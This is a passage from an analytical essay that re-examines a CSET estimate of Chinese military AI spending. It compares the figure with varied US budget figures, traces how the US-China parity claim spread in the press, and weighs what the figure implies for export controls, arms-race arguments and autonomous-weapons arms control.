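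These estimates also change from year to year. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) gives a range of $304 billion to $377 billion for 2024, when the announced budget was $231 billion. A year earlier the department's range was $330 billion to $450 billion, as Bertuca reported in *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* (2024). That range accounted for purchasing power as well as market exchange rates. The upper end fell by $73 billion between the two reports, almost as much as all the equipment spending used to calculate the floor.

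A larger budget would raise the floor only moderately. Fedasiuk and colleagues mention an outside estimate of $252 billion, which would have given a floor of $1.9 billion. Raising the official budget by 32 to 63 percent, as the US Department of Defense does for 2024, would give $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion. This probably overcorrects, since the added money includes veterans' affairs and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary internal security force, and AI equipment is unlikely to take the same share of those costs.

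Converting yuan into dollars is also difficult because a yuan buys more in China than the market exchange rate suggests. Fedasiuk and colleagues write in an endnote that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar. They almost certainly misread the OECD statistic they cite, which is the number of yuan needed to buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. That number was a little over four in 2020, when the market rate was about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, so a given sum bought about 1.6 times as much in China. They did not adjust the floor for purchasing power, and they warned that general price comparisons do not reflect the cost of military goods.

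CSIS cites a better comparison from 2024, in which M. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham used separate conversion rates for different parts of the defence sector. They put China's defence spending in 2024 at about $471 billion, 1.4 times its value at market exchange rates. The same adjustment would raise the $1.6 billion floor to about $2.2 billion, which is what the PLA's purchases would have cost in the United States, though the PLA would have spent the same amount in yuan. The ratio for AI may differ from the defence average, since Chinese engineers are cheaper than American ones but imported chips are not.

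The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimated in December 2026 that the PLA had spent $158 billion on procurement alone in 2024, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The official budget and equipment share for that year imply a much lower figure, about $98 billion, even though it includes research and maintenance.

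China's official budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, which CSIS converts to $276.7 billion. If 42.4 percent of that goes to equipment, the share China reported for 2024, and 1.9 percent of equipment spending goes to AI, AI spending would be $2.2 billion. Using the Long Term Strategy Group's figure instead would give $3.0 billion.

Neither result would be a current estimate, because both would still use AI's share of contracts from eight months of 2020, which has probably changed since. In the later data from McFaul and colleagues, AI-related awards rose by 20 percent between 2023 and 2024, while the announced defence budget grew by 5.2 percent after inflation. The rise from $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion would come almost entirely from larger budgets and changes in the exchange rate. In 2026, for example, the budget grew by 7 percent in yuan but by 13 percent in dollars at the rates CSIS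 used. A current estimate would need a new count of AI-related contracts and of all equipment contracts over the same period, and preferably the prices of both.

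## Comparing the figure with US spending and using it in arguments

Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that if the PLA spends $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI, its AI spending is "likely on par with that of the U.S. military". Their US figures for 2020 were $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. They warned that the two countries define AI differently, count equipment spending differently and publish different amounts of information about it. The executive summary omits this warning and describes PLA investment as "roughly equivalent" to that of the US military.

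### Where the US figures come from

The upper US figures match those in Peltier's *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (2020). Peltier used the Pentagon's budget justification books, which describe each research programme to Congress. Peltier labelled 1,200 programmes by hand, then trained a machine-learning model to sort about 10,000 others by the words in their descriptions. Each programme went into a single category, such as AI, autonomy or hypersonic weapons. For 2020, the AI programmes totalled $1.36 billion and the autonomy programmes $3.5 billion.

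Peltier called this a rough estimate. The model's total for AI research in 2021 was $1.98 billion, while the Pentagon reported $841 million, so Peltier concluded that the model's total included some programmes that were not AI.

The lower figures match the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2021, which was $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) quote that request in the introduction to *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*. The US ranges for 2020 therefore seem to combine a request for 2021 with Peltier's count for 2020, and neither is a record of what the Pentagon spent.

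Konaev, Fedasiuk and their colleagues also made their own, higher estimates. They searched the 2020 budget books for keywords, but only in basic, applied and advanced research, which leaves out the costly later work of building prototypes and upgrading systems in service. The smallest budget items that contained a keyword came to $5.9 billion for AI and $15.5 billion for autonomy over three years. About two-thirds of the AI money was also in the autonomy total. Counting that overlap once gives a combined total of about $5.8 billion a year. The researchers advised treating such totals more as a sign of priorities than as a financial measure.

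Bloomberg Government, which supplied data for *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), also reported $1.4 billion in Pentagon AI contracts and about $5 billion in planned AI research.

| US estimate | What it covers | AI, per year | Autonomy, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for 2021 | The department's own totals | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Peltier, 2020 | Research and development | $1.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
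| Bloomberg Government | Contracts | $1.4 billion | not counted |
| Konaev and colleagues, average for 2018–20 | Early research, smallest budget items | $2.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Konaev and colleagues, highest estimate | Early research, including whole programmes | $3.9 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Bloomberg Government | Planned research | about $5 billion | not counted |

Estimates of US military spending on AI differ about sixfold, even though the Pentagon publishes thousands of pages about its research budget. People can therefore choose a US figure to argue that China is ahead or behind.

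### Comparing the same categories

Fedasiuk and colleagues explain in an endnote that their Chinese figure includes autonomy, which most analyses of US spending count separately from AI. The result of a comparison therefore depends on whether the US figure includes autonomy too.

| Comparison | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy for China, AI alone for the US | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
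| AI and autonomy for both | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |
| AI without vehicles for China (floor only), AI alone for the US | about $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |

China appears to be ahead in the first comparison only because the categories do not match. In the second, where the categories match best, the US spends more and the two ranges barely overlap. The third suggests rough parity but is less exact, because spending on autonomy in US budgets covers more than vehicles.

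Even the second comparison may understate US spending. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe their sources as analyses of budgets for "procurement and research", but both counted only research. The Chinese contracts include finished drones, whereas Peltier's $3.5 billion leaves out any that the Pentagon bought.

The US estimate by Konaev and colleagues is closer in method to the estimate for China. Eight of the 14 Chinese search terms, including "algorithm", "automatic", "robot" and "unmanned", have close equivalents in the US study's list of autonomy keywords. CSET removed about a third of the Chinese matches by hand. Removing a third of the $5.8 billion US figure would leave $3.9 billion, well above the upper end of the estimate for China. This is only a rough check, since the US search covered full programme descriptions and the Chinese search covered only contract names.

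Another check is to apply the method used for China to the US budget. Fedasiuk and colleagues put the 2021 US request for procurement and research at $243 billion, compared with $86 billion of equipment spending in China. If AI and autonomy also took 1.9 percent of the US total, they would cost $4.6 billion. To spend as many dollars on AI as the US military, the PLA would have to devote almost three times as large a share of its equipment money to AI as the US does.

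Lower prices in China narrow the gap. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham multiply Chinese spending by about 1.4 to adjust for defence prices, which would raise the Chinese range to $2.2–3.8 billion. That overlaps much of the US range for AI and autonomy. The US military probably spent more in dollars in 2020, but the difference in what the two militaries could buy may have been small.

China was probably closer to the United States in military spending on AI than in military spending overall. The same three researchers, in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), put China's total military spending for 2024 at about 36 percent of comparable US spending. The midpoint of the range for Chinese military AI spending is about 60 percent of the midpoint of the US range for AI and autonomy, before any adjustment for prices.

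### How the claim spread

The press mostly repeated the claim of parity, but some outlets went further. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* (2021) began by saying that China could be spending "as much or even more" than the United States. The article gave both US ranges but did not add them together, which would have given the US a higher total than China.

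Harnessed Lightning found that only 22 of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers were on any US restriction list. The article also reversed this finding, saying that just 22 were not subject to US Commerce Department restrictions. CSET's web page about the article repeated that China "could be investing more" than the United States.

The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* reported that Chinese spending appeared to be about the same as American spending, and noted that even $2.7 billion was far below the unsubstantiated $70 billion that had circulated in Washington. It also reported that PLA units do not do their own buying, but the five service branches placed 188 of the 343 AI-related orders.

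Fedasiuk was less cautious in an essay for Politico Magazine than in the original study. *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying* (Fedasiuk, 2021) states that the US and Chinese militaries spend "roughly the same amount" on AI, probably over $1.6 billion each. This applies the lower bound of the Chinese estimate to both countries and gives no range for the US.

Later writers dropped more of the context. Fox News compared a Pentagon request for $1.8 billion with "about $1.6 billion" in China, presenting a minimum based on 2020 contracts as an estimate of current spending, though it also quoted a cybersecurity executive, Parham Eftekhari, who cautioned that public estimates of Chinese spending were unverified. The Daily Signal, an American conservative news site, attributed the finding that spending was roughly equal to "reports from China".

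Black and Darken (2024), of the US Navy's Naval Postgraduate School, also made the claim in a paper on AI for wargaming. They wrote that the PLA's AI investment "is now on par" with the Pentagon's, without giving amounts, dates or definitions. They called this parity concerning and argued for more serious investment in AI for wargames. Their wording is close to that of *China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI*, a National Defense magazine article which reported that PLA investment "is now on par with the Pentagon's, experts say".

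### US spending since 2021

The claim that the Chinese and US militaries now spend similar amounts on AI was out of date by 2024. The evidence for it came from Chinese contracts in 2020 and US budget requests for 2020 and 2021, and US military spending on AI has grown a great deal since then.

For fiscal year 2026, the Air Force requested $789 million for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy*. The Army asked for $486 million for basic AI research and development, and the Navy for $185 million for large undersea drones. The Pentagon wanted another $582 million for data labelling and other AI services that all the military branches could use. These four items, which are only a selection, add up to about $2.0 billion.

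The request for fiscal year 2027 is much larger. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal initiative, which would pay for secure data centres, AI chips and supercomputers. That is about eleven times the upper estimate of $2.7 billion for China. But the comparison is uneven, because the US figure includes construction, and a Pentagon official said the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government. The Pentagon's total request of $1.45 trillion also relied on $350 billion from a separate bill that Congress had yet to pass.

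These are requests, and Congress may approve less. Contracts are a better guide to what the government has committed. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Under those from September 2023 to March 2026, the government committed $7.2 billion, or about $2.8 billion a year, compared with about $0.4 billion a year in the previous 20 months. The Defense Department had about three-quarters of the contracts.

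Denford and colleagues also report that the Defense Department's contracts could be worth up to $90.7 billion. That figure is the contracts' potential value, not the amount the department has committed. The search was also narrow, since it would miss a contract for an autonomous drone if the contract did not mention AI.

No equally recent figure exists for China, because the $2.2 billion to $3.0 billion calculated for 2026 still relies on AI's share of contracts in 2020. The available figures therefore do not show whether the rough parity of 2020 still holds in 2026.

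### Arguments for more spending and tighter export controls

Black and Darken used parity with China as a reason for the United States to spend more. Anyone arguing for more spending also has to show what the PLA gets for its money and what the US military could do with more. Two militaries could spend the same amount and end up with very different capabilities, particularly if one can use better commercial technology. The contracts contain little about how well the Chinese systems work.

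It is possible to argue for more US military spending on emerging technologies without citing a Chinese figure. Peltier argued that the Pentagon was neglecting these technologies by comparing its budget with its strategy, which named AI and autonomy among the technologies needed to win future wars. Peltier wanted the Pentagon to move money from other programmes instead of increasing its total budget.

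The argument for tighter export controls depends even less on the spending estimate. Fedasiuk's essay relies mainly on evidence that PLA suppliers use American chips, data and investment, and that few of those suppliers are on US restriction lists. Only seven officers at the Commerce Department reviewed all the applications to sell to organizations on its Entity List. Fedasiuk proposed controlling broad categories of technology instead of listing companies one at a time, and giving the agencies more money to check sales.

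That evidence would matter just as much if the PLA spent half or twice as much on AI. The argument for controls needs evidence that they would keep the technology from the PLA and that China could not easily replace it. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that a severe shortage of advanced chips would probably slow the PLA's adoption of AI, but they also reported warnings from US experts that cutting off the supply could help China's own chip industry. Low spending could make controls harder to enforce, because small orders are easier to pass through intermediaries.

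### Does low spending rule out an arms race?

The same estimate can support the opposite argument, that talk of an AI arms race is exaggerated. MIT Technology Review used CSET's earlier estimate of Chinese research spending to challenge the belief that China was greatly outspending the United States. The 2021 estimate strengthens this argument, because the Chinese range is about 1 percent of China's official defence budget for 2021, and the US range for AI and autonomy is less than 1 percent of the $705 billion the Pentagon requested for that year.

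Harnessed Lightning is good evidence against the $70 billion figure as a measure of military spending, but it does not rule out an arms race. In an arms race, rivals build up their forces in response to each other, and an estimate for a single year can't show whether each side is spending more or why. Small sums can also matter more in AI than in shipbuilding, because a military can copy working software cheaply.

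More recent evidence suggests competition, at least on the American side. According to The Star's *The AI race* (2026), President Donald Trump proposed raising military spending by about 50 percent, to $1.5 trillion in 2027, amid growing concern at the Pentagon about China's progress in AI. The AI Arsenal request alone is six times the upper US estimate for AI and autonomy in 2020. Whether China is responding with similar increases is unknown.

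### Lethal autonomous weapons

Fedasiuk and colleagues discuss the danger of an arms race mainly in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. They describe China's position as two-faced, because its government publicly calls for a ban on such weapons while preparing a legal defence for developing them. They also call the Chinese government's definition of these weapons "extraordinarily narrow", so China could support a ban that covered very few of them.

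Chinese officers disagree about military AI. In 2021, three PLA researchers responded to reports that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked a person in Libya without human control. They wrote that fully autonomous weapons lacked moral responsibility and seriously challenged international humanitarian law. Earlier CSET research had found PLA officers and defence engineers who worried that AI could weaken China's air defences, expose its command systems to attack or leave less time to respond in a crisis. Other officers think war will become too fast for people to respond without fully automated systems.

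Fedasiuk and colleagues argue that the speed of AI development, a lack of interest in safety measures and distrust between the United States and China are creating a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and the other feels less safe and arms itself in turn. Spending estimates can make this worse if each government plans around the highest estimate of its rival's spending.

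Fedasiuk's essay is more reassuring about autonomous weapons than the original study. Fedasiuk writes that China "doesn't appear focused on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch", because command systems and targeting software were the least common purchases. Harnessed Lightning concludes, based on research papers as well as contracts, that the PLA might still build weapons that find and attack people on their own. The share of PLA-sponsored papers about military target recognition was rising every year, and a laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology was working on missiles that recognize their own targets.

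The study's conclusion is better supported. Public orders for small items reveal little about secret weapons programmes. The research papers show that Chinese laboratories were working on the necessary technology, but they don't show that the PLA had decided to deploy it without human control.

### Could parity help arms control?

CSET's estimate gives only weak support to the argument that, because the two militaries are roughly equal, neither would have to give up a large lead by accepting limits on military AI. "Harnessed Lightning" does not make this argument. Similar spending does not mean similar capabilities, and a government that expects to pull ahead has little reason to accept limits even if it is level today. The large US requests for 2026 and 2027 also make parity a less convincing starting point for talks.

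Limits on spending would also be very hard to verify. Estimates of US military AI spending around 2020 ranged from $0.8 billion to about $5 billion, even though the United States publishes much more about its defence budget than China does. Limits on particular weapons would avoid having to count money, but inspectors would still have to establish how much a weapon can do without a person. Fedasiuk and colleagues often could not tell from a contract whether a drone flew itself or had a remote pilot. To check whether a drone could also choose its own targets, inspectors would need access to its software, which neither military is likely to grant easily.
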